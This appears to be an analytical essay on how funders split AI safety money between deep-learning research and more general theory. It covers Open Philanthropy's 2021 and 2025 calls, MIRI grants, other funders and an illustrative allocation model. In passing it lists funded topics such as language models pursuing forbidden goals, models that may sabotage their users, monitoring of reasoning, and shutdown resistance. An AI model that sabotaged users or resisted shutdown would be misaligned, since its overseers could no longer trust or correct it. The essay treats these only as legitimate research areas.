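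Bergal replied that the call was an experiment and that Open Philanthropy didn't yet know whether it would issue more. She was open to including directions that served both, and asked for suggestions. She was also happy to fund proposals that fit the existing directions and applied to both, but reviewers would judge them on "how well they address the DL-focused challenges" in the call.

In Open Philanthropy's discussion thread, Carey suggested two topics, models of AI safety and analysis of how AI systems fail, and admitted that he was "obviously biased". Neither became a separate direction in the final call, although some analysis of failures would fit under the direction on measuring risks.

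Suppose a team wants $600,000 to repeat the moved-cheese test on three kinds of learner, with $200,000 each for a neural network, an evolved controller and a system that learns explicit rules. The project is eligible because Open Philanthropy wanted measurements of systems that learn the wrong goal. But under Bergal's rule, reviewers will give credit only for what the results show about large neural networks.

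The other two systems have some value under this rule because they could help show whether a fault is specific to neural networks. But a rival team that spent the whole $600,000 on neural networks could test many more of them and would probably get a better score.

Suppose the three-system project is worth 6 points for deep learning and 6 for other kinds of AI, while the rival project is worth 7 and 0. Under Bergal's rule, reviewers compare 6 with 7 and choose the rival. If they instead gave results about other systems a weight of w, the three-system project would score

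6 + 6w

which is more than 7 whenever w is above one sixth. A funder who thought results about other kinds of AI were worth even a fifth as much would therefore make the opposite choice.

The rule has a good defence. Every funding call needs a scope, and without this one, reviewers would have to compare the value of findings about evolved controllers and findings about neural networks, which nobody has an agreed way to do. The rule also doesn't disadvantage a project that is both general and the best available for deep learning.

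But most experiments that cover several kinds of AI have to give up some depth on each, because every extra system costs money. A sensible team would notice this and drop the evolved controller before applying, so the rule would change the research without anyone rejecting a proposal.

Theoretical research may be at less of a disadvantage, since proving a theorem about all three systems can take no more work than proving one about a single system. Researchers would still have to connect the theorem to human feedback or wrong goals in large networks, which a proof about the off-switch game wouldn't do by itself.

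### Who received the money

The published total for the 2021 call has changed twice, with each figure replacing the one before. Open Philanthropy, which recommends grants to the foundation Good Ventures, first reported $14,459,002, with an award date of April 2022. Open Philanthropy updated the total to $15,700,072 in March 2024, and Good Ventures listed $16,604,737 after another update in May 2025.

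The list of recipients also changed. The first version had 24 names, including four people with no institution beside them. The later versions omit those four and add four university researchers. Neither funder explains the change, and both introduce the names with "include", so the four may still have received money.

On the latest list, eight of the 24 recipients are under truthful and honest AI, seven under human feedback, six under interpretability, two under measuring risks, and one under "other". Measuring risks, the direction closest to Carey's suggestions, has the fewest recipients of the four directions. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, first author of *The Off-Switch Game*, is under truthful and honest AI. A researcher known for general work could evidently win a grant, but the list doesn't describe any of the projects, so we can't tell how many would also help with other kinds of AI.

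Open Philanthropy had very few people to judge the proposals. According to *New roles on my team*, a later recruitment post by one of its grantmakers, Beckstead and two colleagues left the technical safety team in 2021. For a while nobody was in overall charge, and Bergal managed smaller grants, including this call. Scoring every proposal twice, once for deep learning and once for everything else, would have been a lot of work for such a small staff.

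Open Philanthropy set looser rules for its AI researcher fellowship. It chose the example topics by imagining that people would build powerful AI with the methods "most often used today", but it encouraged applicants to propose other topics and wanted fellows to work out for themselves what was most valuable. It also admitted that its suggested reading probably over-represented recent papers, deep learning papers, and papers by people it had talked to.

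### The 2025 call

Three years later, the sums were larger and the topics were closer to current products. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) announced plans to spend roughly $40 million over five months on 21 research areas, and more if there were enough good applications. Most grants would be between $50,000 and $5 million. Applicants began with a 300-word summary, so proposing an unusual idea took little work.

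Open Philanthropy marked eight research areas as its favourites and three as areas where it would have a "high bar", and it encouraged anyone considering more than one area to avoid those three. The eight favourites are all about language models or what happens inside neural networks. One is about finding inputs that make a language model pursue goals its developers tried to forbid. Another is about testing whether people can safely use a model that may be trying to sabotage them.

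Two worries guided Open Philanthropy's choice of research areas. The first was that language-model agents might soon do most office work and develop goals that nobody gave them. The second was that many safety techniques would stop working on AI far more capable than people, because they rely on the AI being unable to outsmart its supervisors. The second worry is a reason to want deeper theory, and the funder said it wanted some.

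Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, later added that proposals should either study large language models or offer insights "plausibly transferable" to them.

This differs from Bergal's rule in two ways. The target is narrower, because in 2021 a project could be about any large neural network, while a study of Yann LeCun's video-prediction models would now have to offer lessons for language models. But the required connection is looser, since a project doesn't have to study a language model. The team with three maze-running systems could argue that a result from its rule learner would carry over to language models. The team might do better than in 2021 if reviewers were convinced, and worse if they thought mazes had little to do with language models.

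### Tests for theory and work on agency

Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), a guide to the 21 areas in its request for proposals on technical AI safety, set out the funder's requirements for theory. One area was inductive biases, the tendencies of training methods to produce some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. Singular learning theory is one attempt to explain these biases.

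To be eligible, theorists had to avoid relying heavily on assumptions that fail in realistic situations and check that real neural networks don't commonly violate their claims. Their research also had to be feasible to apply to systems like language models. Open Philanthropy preferred regular experiments, first on toy models and then on real language models as early as possible.

It said that experiments were usually better than mathematics for answering questions about today's language models. But some questions are about every possible input or output, and no experiment can test every case. It expected theory to become more necessary as AI improves, partly because people may have reason to distrust what an advanced system tells them.

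Marcus Hutter's AIXI would fail this test as it stands, because it needs unlimited computing power. The idea behind assistance games would do better, since researchers have trained a neural network that uses it to help build houses in Minecraft. Researchers would still need to explain how the idea could work for a language model.

Requiring this kind of check seems right to me for a funder worried about language models, because it would exclude theorems that are true but don't describe any machine people will build. But it would also make some general theory ineligible, such as a result that held for planners and evolved programs but failed for neural networks. Someone worried about a change of paradigm might be very interested in such a result.

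Open Philanthropy preferred that work on agency include experiments, but didn't require it. It said it might support research into how to identify agents, which kinds of superintelligent mind would remain stable when they reflect on themselves, and whether an AI represents its goals separately from its beliefs. It said past research on agency had been extremely difficult and "divorced from real-world AI systems", partly because it was about powerful systems that didn't exist yet. It suggested using artificial environments where something like agency emerges without being designed to test methods for identifying agents.

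That is reasonable to ask of John Wentworth's programme, for example, which already aims to make claims that evidence from real systems could disprove, but it is harder to ask of someone who studies ideal reasoners.

### Three areas with a high bar

Most of the work this debate is about falls in the three areas marked with daggers: more transparent AI designs, conceptual research (including the work on agency), and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence.

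Researchers with a new design had to eventually build a language model at least as capable as Pythia-70m, a very small public model, and investigate whether people could interpret it more easily than existing ones. Rewriting part of a model as sentences, a logical circuit or a network of probabilities wouldn't count as significant progress by itself. Open Philanthropy pointed out that people can also describe the multiplications inside a neural network in ordinary language, so a system isn't necessarily easy to understand just because its parts are symbols.

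Open Philanthropy was willing to consider designs at various distances from current models. Lessons from a closer design are more likely to transfer, and companies are more likely to be able to adopt it, but a more distant design could be much easier to understand. The requirement to build a language model still ruled out the most distant options, such as a pure planner.

Applicants proposing new approaches to superintelligence needed a record of progress in a hard field where feedback is scarce. They also had to make a strong case that they could solve the central problems, and have some chance to test their ideas in the real world.

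Open Philanthropy said it set these high bars for transparent designs and conceptual research because they had attracted interest "out of proportion" to how much progress people could make on them. It said new approaches to superintelligence had failed to make clear progress, especially on matching the efficiency of current language models. For all three areas, it added that "we may lack the expertise to distinguish useful proposals from off-target proposals".

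A funder might spend less on a field because the field rarely makes progress, or because the funder's reviewers can't tell good proposals from bad ones. Spending less makes sense in the first case, but in the second the funder should look for better reviewers.

Suppose 10 out of 100 proposals are good. A reviewer who judges proposals correctly 90% of the time will approve 9 good ones and 9 bad ones, so half the grants go to good projects. A reviewer who is right 60% of the time will approve 6 good ones and 36 bad ones, so only 14% of the grants go to good projects. Being stricter would save the second reviewer money but wouldn't do much to help them pick the right projects.

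The caution is understandable, but it doesn't show that the rejected work is worthless. Open Philanthropy similarly called the whole list "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with". It also said it was extremely far from certain that the current research directions would be enough to make superintelligent AI safe.

One of its proposals did address the problem. For new approaches to superintelligence, it expected to consider "planning grants" of three or six months. Applicants could use that time to write out their idea and discuss it with advisers. A mistaken grant would then cost much less than a two-year one, and the reviewers would have more to judge at the end.

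### What followed the 2025 call

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, received a $1.1 million award from the 2025 call for collaborations with outside researchers, according to Good Ventures. MATS's *Coefficient Giving*, an advertisement for a training fellowship, says that the technical safety team made more than $150 million in grants in 2025. That total includes grants made outside the $40 million call.

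In 2026 Coefficient Giving began to rely less on open applications and put more effort into deciding what the field lacked, then recruiting someone to start an organisation that would supply it. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a May recruitment post by one of its staff, says Coefficient Giving expected to make about $1 billion in AI grants that year with money from Good Ventures. One of its open calls, Project Tailwind, is for founders who will take on AI safety problems "that no one owns".

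This could help general research if the staff decide it is one of the gaps. But the examples in the May post are a scorecard for AI companies, better monitoring of written reasoning, ways to verify agreements, and more outside auditors. Only the monitoring is research on how to make a particular kind of AI safe, and it is among the most tailored safety research.

Under the new approach, a researcher's own proposal also matters less than the funder's view of what is missing. Someone like Carey could ask about a draft call in public, but would find it harder to comment on a strategy that staff work out among themselves. The MATS advertisement mentions work on future calls, so the funder has not stopped using them entirely.

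Coefficient Giving is now limited more by staff than by money. According to the May post, a new grantmaker would probably distribute more than $30 million in the first year, and hiring one fewer person usually leaves that money unspent for another year. One reader objected that he could name five organisations that could each use another $10 million well. The grantmaker replied that some might fall below Coefficient Giving's standard and the staff had no time to reassess others.

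A grantmaker who has to distribute $30 million in a year won't have long to evaluate a $100,000 proposal full of unfamiliar mathematics. That would put much of agent foundations at a disadvantage, even if the grantmaker had nothing against the field.

### Money for MIRI and agent foundations

Open Philanthropy had also supported the best-known centre of general research, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) describes a grant of $2,652,500 over two years. Open Philanthropy had earlier given MIRI $3.75 million over three years from 2017, and it gave another $7,703,750 in 2020. The three grants add up to about $14.1 million, almost as much as the first total for the 2021 call.

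The comparison is rough because the grants to MIRI were for general support. MIRI could spend them on workshops, internships and a summer programme as well as research, and some of its research was about machine learning. Still, Open Philanthropy had not paid only for tailored work, though the 2021 call alone might suggest it had.

Open Philanthropy also chose the amount of its 2019 grant to MIRI differently, by combining committee members' judgments. MIRI didn't have to show how each project would help with large neural networks. General support suits theory well, since a researcher can change direction when a proof fails, but the funder has to trust the organisation.

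MIRI chose to end its agent-foundations team in 2024; no funder had ordered it to. Its leaders had considered changing the team's focus or making it an independent group that MIRI would sponsor. They still thought the research was worth doing, but weren't hopeful enough about it to keep supporting it. They had turned mainly to persuading people to halt the development of advanced AI.

Some former members then looked for money elsewhere. A new network called AFFINE applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund on behalf of several of them but received relatively little, and individuals had to apply separately. It is unclear how much this reflected the fund's view of the research, since a funder might like a theorist's work and still hesitate to support a group with no settled leadership or home.

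MIRI's decision to stop funding agent foundations gives other funders a reason to be cautious, because MIRI had made the case for this work. But the decision doesn't prove that agent foundations had failed, since MIRI's leaders were pessimistic about most alignment research, including research tailored to deep learning.

Open Philanthropy continued to fund some general research outside the two calls. It gave $75,000 over 18 months for a contest on how to design or train AI systems that don't resist shutdown, according to Longterm Wiki's *AI Alignment Awards*. The subject is very general, but the grant was less than 0.5% of the latest total for the 2021 call.

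Paul Christiano once proposed almost the opposite rule for a smaller amount of money. In *AI alignment topics*, an undated list of projects he wanted to fund, he expected the money to go either to topics outside the usual paradigms of machine learning and AI or to researchers with unusual backgrounds. For instance, he asked whether anyone could design an aligned AI if they had an impossibly powerful computer, and whether alignment is harder for systems that evolve through culture. He also wanted better ways to understand machine-learning models, so he didn't exclude deep learning.

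Christiano made the best-known argument for working on prosaic AI, but here he looked for neglected topics. These positions are consistent, since someone can think most researchers should study neural networks and still give their own money to the few who study something else.

### Funders with other rules

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the Alignment Project, which has a much broader scope than either of Open Philanthropy's calls. The UK government's *The Alignment Project* describes grants of up to £1 million, sometimes more, and says progress will need fields from cognitive science to information theory. Neither of those two fields depends on how developers build AI.

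AISI's *How to apply* (2025) lists five criteria for reviewers: whether a proposal is relevant, feasible, innovative and "actionable", and whether the team is likely to deliver with the resources it requests. None mentions deep learning. The team with three maze-running systems could therefore get full credit for all three, as long as it showed that the results would help people build or use AI safely. A theorist who studies ideal agents might find "actionable" the hardest criterion to meet, because it calls for clear outputs that someone can apply.

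AISI also does more to help with unusual proposals. Each shortlisted team spends four weeks improving its application with an expert, and then a panel without that expert assesses it. This is one way to address the lack of expertise that Open Philanthropy admitted to, but it requires many experts.

The criteria are broad, but the money may still go to a narrower range of work, because each contributing organisation may also score applications by its own rules. The backers include Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, whose products use deep learning. AISI reports that OpenAI alone provided £5.6 million. These companies have an interest in safety methods they can use soon. They may not have steered the grants, but applicants can't tell from the shared criteria what each backer prefers.

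ARIA, a British research agency, also funds safety research, but its Safeguarded AI programme supports a particular approach, which aims at mathematical guarantees like those that Dalrymple and colleagues propose. This differs from both AISI's open rule and Open Philanthropy's focus on neural networks. A project on checking an AI's actions against a world model could suit ARIA very well but could face a high bar at Open Philanthropy if it counted as a new approach to aligning superintelligence.

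The table shows the scale of three private funders alongside the Alignment Project. The private funders' figures are estimates from the *AI safety funder bulletin*.

| Funder | Money | What it supports | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | £27 million in total | Alignment and control research from many fields | Has announced its first 60 grants |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million in 2025, about $30 million expected in 2026 | Work on long-term survival, mostly on risks from AI | Applications closed, with recommendations due between September and November |
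| Lightcone Commons | About $20 million expected in 2026 | Projects chosen by the Survival and Flourishing Fund's method, with up to four rounds a year | First recommendations due on 23 October |
| Long-Term Future Fund | About $3 million a year, though past totals were higher | Grants of $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals and new projects | In transition, so money may arrive late |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from the investor Jaan Tallinn. His stated priorities include off-switches, limits on how fast AI develops and liability laws, most of which would apply to an AI system however it worked. He also wants safety specifications, which a researcher could write for a planner or a neural network. But many of these priorities are about policy, so they don't necessarily mean much funding for general technical research.

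The fund hires people for a month or two to investigate applications, according to one of them, who commented on the May recruitment post. They are often well-connected members of the AI safety community. They bring judgments that a permanent staff might lack, and one of them could understand agent foundations. But they have little time to study a difficult proposal or see how earlier grants turned out.

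The Long-Term Future Fund specialises in small grants to independent researchers, so it is the natural place for a lone theorist to apply. Someone proving theorems may need only a year's salary. The fund's present difficulties could therefore hurt general research more than one would expect from its size, especially now that MIRI no longer employs a team to do general research.

### What the grant records can't show

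We can't tell from these records whether reviewers are biased against general research, because we don't know which proposals they rejected. Suppose 90 people propose work on neural networks, 10 propose work on other kinds of AI, and reviewers accept a fifth of each group. The funder would then announce 18 grants for neural networks and 2 for other kinds of AI, even though the reviewers treated both groups alike.

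The wording of the call may have caused the imbalance before review by discouraging other researchers from applying. Equal acceptance rates can also hide unfair reviewing. If only the best general researchers apply, they should succeed more often than the average applicant, so an equal rate of one fifth would suggest that reviewers are being too hard on them.

Open Philanthropy's own statements are the best evidence of a tilt toward deep learning. It has said that it chose areas its evaluators knew, recommended too many deep learning papers, and doubted its ability to judge some of the alternatives. These statements show where familiarity influenced its choices, but not that the choices were wrong. Its staff may know more about deep learning because deep learning matters more.

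Totals are unreliable in other ways. The *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates that Coefficient Giving made about $400 million in AI safety grants in 2025, but this includes only published grants. The bulletin also counts some money twice, when one funder gives to another. General support isn't broken down to show how much went to work on neural networks.

Even complete and accurate funding totals would be hard to compare, because experiments on neural networks often need a lot of computing power. In the draft application form for its 2021 call, Open Philanthropy encouraged applicants to use more computing power than academic grants usually cover. A theorist needs little besides a salary, so a funder could support equal numbers of both kinds of researcher and still spend far more on neural network research.

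## How to divide a research budget under uncertainty

A funder with complete records of every past grant would still have to decide how much of the next budget to spend on general research. The answer depends on how likely deep learning is to last, how well general results work for neural networks, and how much each kind of research achieves for its cost. People disagree about all of these, but a simple model can show which disagreements matter most. The model below is made up for illustration. No funder uses it, and its numbers are guesses.

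### A simple model

Let p be the probability that the AI systems that matter are deep-learning systems. Let t be the share of a general result's value that carries over to deep-learning systems. If t is 0.3, a theorem worth 10 points to someone with a logical planner is worth 3 to someone with a neural network. Let a be the productivity of tailored research and b the productivity of general research.

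Assume for now that tailored research is worthless for other kinds of AI, and that returns diminish as the square root of spending, so four times the money brings twice the progress. If a funder spends T on tailored research and G on general research, the expected value is

p × a × √T + (p × t + 1 − p) × b × √G

The part in brackets is the average usefulness of general research. It keeps only the fraction t of its value if deep learning lasts, and all of it otherwise. The best split is the one where an extra dollar would do equally well on either side, which happens when

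T / G = [p × a / ((p × t + 1 − p) × b)]²

Suppose tailored research is twice as productive as general research, perhaps because researchers can test their ideas on real systems. Then a is 1 and b is 0.5. If p is 90% and t is 30%, the ratio is (0.9 / 0.185)², or about 24 to 1, and general research gets about 4% of the money. The table shows this case and three others.

| Chance of deep learning (p) | Transfer (t) | Best share for general research | Gain over funding only tailored research |
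|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 4% | 2% |
| 90% | 80% | 17% | 10% |
| 60% | 30% | 19% | 11% |
| 60% | 80% | 35% | 24% |

Raising t from 30% to 80% increases the general share about as much as lowering p from 90% to 60%, because a funder confident in deep learning expects general research to be useful mainly for neural networks. When p is 90% and t is 30%, the average usefulness of general research is 0.37, of which 0.27 comes from neural networks. So two people who agree that deep learning will probably last can still differ by a factor of four on how much general research to fund. Most of the public argument has been about p, although the evidence about t is at least as thin.

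The split also depends on the productivities, which nobody has measured. With p at 90% and t at 80%, halving b cuts the share for general research from 17% to 5%.

The exact split matters less than the range of answers suggests. A funder who couldn't choose between the four cases and gave 17% of the budget to general research would lose at most about 2.5% of the achievable value in any of them, but could lose 19% by giving it nothing. If the model is roughly right, avoiding an extreme split matters more than settling every argument first.

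### Whether to diversify at all

In *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, Krakovna (2017) recommends that safety researchers work under different assumptions about future AI, so that at least some of those assumptions turn out to be right. On this view, a line of research is worthwhile if it covers a reasonable assumption that others neglect. Krakovna thought MIRI's controversial research was useful for this reason, and wanted more people to study less popular AI designs, such as evolution strategies and systems built from many separate modules.

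Comparing a research budget to a financial portfolio can be misleading. Investors diversify because they accept a lower average return in exchange for less risk. A funder that wants to make a catastrophe as unlikely as possible has no reason to accept less progress on average. It should diversify only because the hundredth researcher on a topic usually adds less than the first few.

The case for diversifying therefore depends on how quickly returns diminish. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) assumes that they diminish faster than in the model above. If nobody knows how hard a problem is, even to within a factor of a thousand, each doubling of the total work might add about the same chance of solving it. Under that assumption, the best ratio of T to G is no longer squared, and the general shares in the four cases rise to 17%, 31%, 33% and 42%. A different rate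 could substantially change these conclusions, as Cotton-Barratt warned about his own models.

Returns could also increase as spending grows. If half a solution to alignment is useless, a funder might do best to concentrate on the most likely kind of AI until someone solves alignment for it. I doubt this describes most safety research, since a better test for deception is useful even if nobody can yet prevent deception. But it may describe some theoretical programmes, where a proof with a missing step doesn't establish the result.

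### Minimum team size

In the model, a funder can buy a tiny amount of general research, but in practice a lone researcher usually achieves little. Suppose a new general programme costs $1 million to set up before it produces any results. In this model, the programme is worth starting only if the general share of the whole budget is more than $1 million. That requires a whole budget of more than about $25 million when p is 90% and t is 30%, but only about $3 million when p is 60% and t is 80%.

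This supports Rohin Shah's argument that a very small field shouldn't diversify, but the field is no longer very small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that technical AI safety has the equivalent of about 600 full-time workers, up from 300 in 2022, and that the number has grown by about 21% a year. Four per cent of 600 is 24 people, enough for several small teams. Shah's argument therefore no longer justifies having no general programmes, though it can still justify refusing to start a tenth.

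### Switching later

Shah also wanted researchers to be ready to switch if a new paradigm appeared. If they could switch, there would be less need to fund general research now. Suppose there is an even chance that the field would get enough warning to do the same research later. Doing it early is then worth half as much for other kinds of AI. With p at 60% and t at 30%, the share for general research falls from 19% to 9%. If the field were certain to get enough warning, the share would fall to 2%, because doing the research early would help only with neural networks.

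Warning of a new AI design comes early enough only if researchers have time to learn the new subject and then do the work. If a new design took three years to become dangerous and safety researchers needed 18 months to retrain, they would have 18 months left for the research. A project that needs five years would not finish in time, however much money it received.

A funder can switch approaches faster if it keeps a small group who already understand the alternatives. If each member could train one newcomer a year, and the newcomers could then do the same, a group of 8 would grow to 64 in three years, while a group of 2 would grow to only 16. This growth could make the original group worth funding even if its papers were not very useful, but only if its members want to teach and follow developments outside their speciality.

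Tailored research may also keep some of its value after a change of paradigm, as some interpretability tools did when researchers moved them from transformers to Mamba. Krakovna similarly argues that studying current systems can teach us something general even if future systems are different. If tailored research kept 30% of its value for other kinds of AI, the share for general research with p at 60% and t at 30% would fall from 19% to 14%. The share would hardly change for a funder with p at 90%, who doesn't expect to need that remaining value.

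### When to pay for theory

Theory often takes a long time, and a result that arrives after the danger is worthless. But starting early also has a drawback, because the further away a threat is, the harder it is to see which work will help. The philosopher Toby Ord called this nearsightedness in a 2014 article for the Global Priorities Project. Someone could spend ten years on a safety problem and then find that it was the wrong one, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved it anyway. Ord thought specific research done in 2014 might plausibly be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later. He preferred to put early effort into things that would be useful whatever happened, such as recruiting people and working out which risks mattered.

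But Ord made an exception for research with many steps that have to be done in order. Hiring more builders won't let anyone finish the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth. This was the part of his argument he was least certain of, since the business examples he knew involved delays of only a couple of years. The exception still fits agent foundations better than it fits most safety research, because each theorem may depend on definitions that took years to find.

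His estimate also assumed that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. In *Broad Timelines* (Ord, 2026), he gives 2038 as his median date for AI that could take over the world if misaligned and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He is very unsure, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years. There is now much less time to wait for a clearer view.

Ord puts the chance that such AI arrives within five years at about one in five. A project that takes five years to produce results therefore keeps about 80% of its expected value, and he thinks people in the field underrate such projects, including foundational research. In the model, multiplying b by 0.8 cuts the general share from 17% to 12% when p is 90% and t is 80%, which is a large reduction but not a reason to abandon theory.

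One reader of Ord's essay disagreed with its emphasis and gave a 50% chance that AI research will be fully automated within five years. The reader argued that work aimed at an early arrival would still be fairly useful if AI came later, while work aimed at a later arrival would be less useful if it came early. Ord is less keen on approaches tailored to today's world if AI takes longer, and points out that transformers didn't exist nine years earlier. The reader's claim is plausible for tests of behaviour, which work on many designs, but less plausible for tools that depend on one design.

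Cotton-Barratt compared the same two possibilities with numbers. In his model, the value of a little extra work on a problem is proportional to

probability × relevance / total resources

where the total includes everything people will spend on the problem before they need a solution. He collected estimates from colleagues in Oxford for AI arriving within 20 years of 2015 and for AI arriving in the 50 years after that. The median answers made early AI 0.22 times as likely, current work on it 1.5 times as relevant, and the resources for the later problem 10 times as large. Extra work on the early problem was therefore worth

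0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

times as much. In a second model, in which today's work attracts more researchers in future, work on the later problem was worth about half as much again as work on the early one. He had only five to eight answers to each question, and the estimates of the ratio of resources ranged from 1.4 to 30, so 3.3 is very rough.

Cotton-Barratt suggested that when time is short, it may be better to assume a particular kind of AI and solve the problem for that case than to look for a comprehensive solution. That favours tailored research. But a funder who considers the total resources going to each approach would favour whichever one others neglect, which may be general research.

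### What the rest of the field already funds

The best shares in the table are for the whole field, not for each funder in it. Suppose general research gets 2% of the field's money and the best share is 17%. A donor with $1 million in a field that spends hundreds of millions should give the whole million to general research, not just 17% of it, because general research's share of the field's money would still be far below 17%.

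If general research gets 2% of the total, an extra dollar spent on it would achieve about 1.4 times as much as an extra dollar spent on tailored research, even with p at 90% and t at 30%. With p at 60% and t at 80%, it would achieve about five times as much.

The actual share of general researchers is hard to work out. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists three active agent-foundations groups with 8 people between them, since MIRI closed its team of 10. Adding 4 theorists at the Alignment Research Center makes 12, or 2% of the total. The Center for Human-Compatible AI and LawZero have 10 people each, but the analysis lists the first under reinforcement learning and the second as miscellaneous. Counting all 20 as general researchers would raise the share to about 5%, which is already slightly too much if p is 90% and t is 30%, but far too little in the other three cases.

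These are also counts of people, not money. The analyst estimated them from team pages, LinkedIn and published research, with some guesswork. Several readers thought the totals were too low, especially for Anthropic and Google DeepMind. If they are right, the share of people doing general research is probably even lower, because both companies mostly study neural networks.

Coefficient Giving accounts for so much of the field's spending that if it gave everything to neglected work, that work would soon stop being neglected, so it can't reason like a small donor. Small donors also have to consider how other funders will react. If a donor takes over funding a theory group and Coefficient Giving moves its own money from that group to interpretability, the donor has in effect paid for interpretability. Funders could avoid some of this by telling each other what they plan to support.

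### When reviewers can't judge the work

General research is worth less to a funder that can't tell good proposals from bad ones. In an earlier example, accurate reviewers gave half their grants to good projects, while poor reviewers gave only 14% of theirs. If b is 0.5 with accurate reviewers, it would be about 0.14 with poor ones. With p at 90% and t at 80%, the best share of the budget for general research would fall from 17% to less than 2%.

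So a high bar, like the one Open Philanthropy set for conceptual research in 2025, can be sensible for a funder that can't get better reviewers. But in this example, better reviewers would make the whole budget about 9% more effective. A funder with $100 million would have to spend nearly $19 million more to get the same improvement, which is far more than it costs to hire a few experts.

Outside reviewers who have spent years on agent foundations will tend to think it matters, so a funder can ask them which proposals are technically sound but decide for itself how much money the subject should get. A separate fund goes further by letting specialists make the grants. That suits a funder whose staff have no time for small, difficult proposals, but the specialists will rarely recommend closing their own fund. The funder could therefore set the fund's size for a few years and then ask people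 from outside the subject to review its results.

Krakovna mentions a cheaper option of removing the weak proposals and holding a lottery among the rest. This makes sense when reviewers can recognise a bad proposal but can't rank the good ones. In the same example, where one proposal in ten was good, even a lottery among all the proposals would have done almost as well as the poor reviewers, who may also have favoured topics they knew. Accurate reviewers would still do better than a lottery.

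### Scoring research that serves both

A project that helps with both neural networks and other kinds of AI doesn't fit into either part of the budget, so its chances of funding depend on how reviewers score it. Suppose the earlier choice between a project on three kinds of learner and one on neural networks only also included a third project at the same cost. The first two keep their earlier scores. The third studies only planners, and is worth nothing for deep learning and 9 points for other AI.

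| Project | Deep-learning value alone | Simple sum | Weighted sum, p = 90% | Weighted sum, p = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three kinds of learner | 6 | 12 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Neural networks only | 7 | 7 | 6.3 | 4.2 |
| Planners only | 0 | 9 | 0.9 | 3.6 |

If a funder counts only a project's value for deep learning, as Open Philanthropy did in its 2021 call, specialists in neural networks gain at the expense of teams whose work applies to both deep learning and other systems, and the planner team has no chance of funding. Reviewing is also easier, because reviewers have to understand only one kind of system.

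A simple sum helps the team with three learners most, but it also ranks the planner project above the neural-network project. The sum treats both kinds of AI as equally likely to matter, which few funders believe. Weighting each value by its probability corrects this. The project that serves both kinds of AI then beats the neural-network project whenever p is below about 86%. At 90% it narrowly loses, so a funder that confident in deep learning can fairly reject it.

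The weighted sum is the best of these rules in principle, but it requires somebody to estimate the value for other kinds of AI and the funder to state its p. Applicants who are good at describing distant benefits will gain at the expense of those who make modest claims. Reviewers could limit this by asking for evidence of transfer, such as the same result on two very different systems.

A funder could avoid comparing the two kinds of value by reserving a share of its money, say 15%, for projects that serve both. These projects would compete only with each other, which would help their teams, including some that would lose under a weighted sum. Some tailored projects would narrowly miss out because the main budget is smaller. Projects only on planners would also lose, unless the funder lets them apply for the reserved money too. Some teams would probably add a token decision tree to a study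 of transformers to qualify, so reviewers should ask what they would learn from the extra system. If too few good proposals arrive, the funder should return any unused money to the main budget.

A funder can also cover both kinds of AI by funding a separate project for each. Cotton-Barratt suggested that separate efforts for different scenarios may be better than a single strategy for all of them. Under the square-root rule, giving half the money to the neural-network team and half to the planner team would produce about 4.9 points for deep learning and 6.4 for other AI. With p at 60%, that is worth about 5.5 points, less than the 6 from the team with three learners. But if that team's project were worth only 5 points for each kind of AI, the two separate grants would be better.
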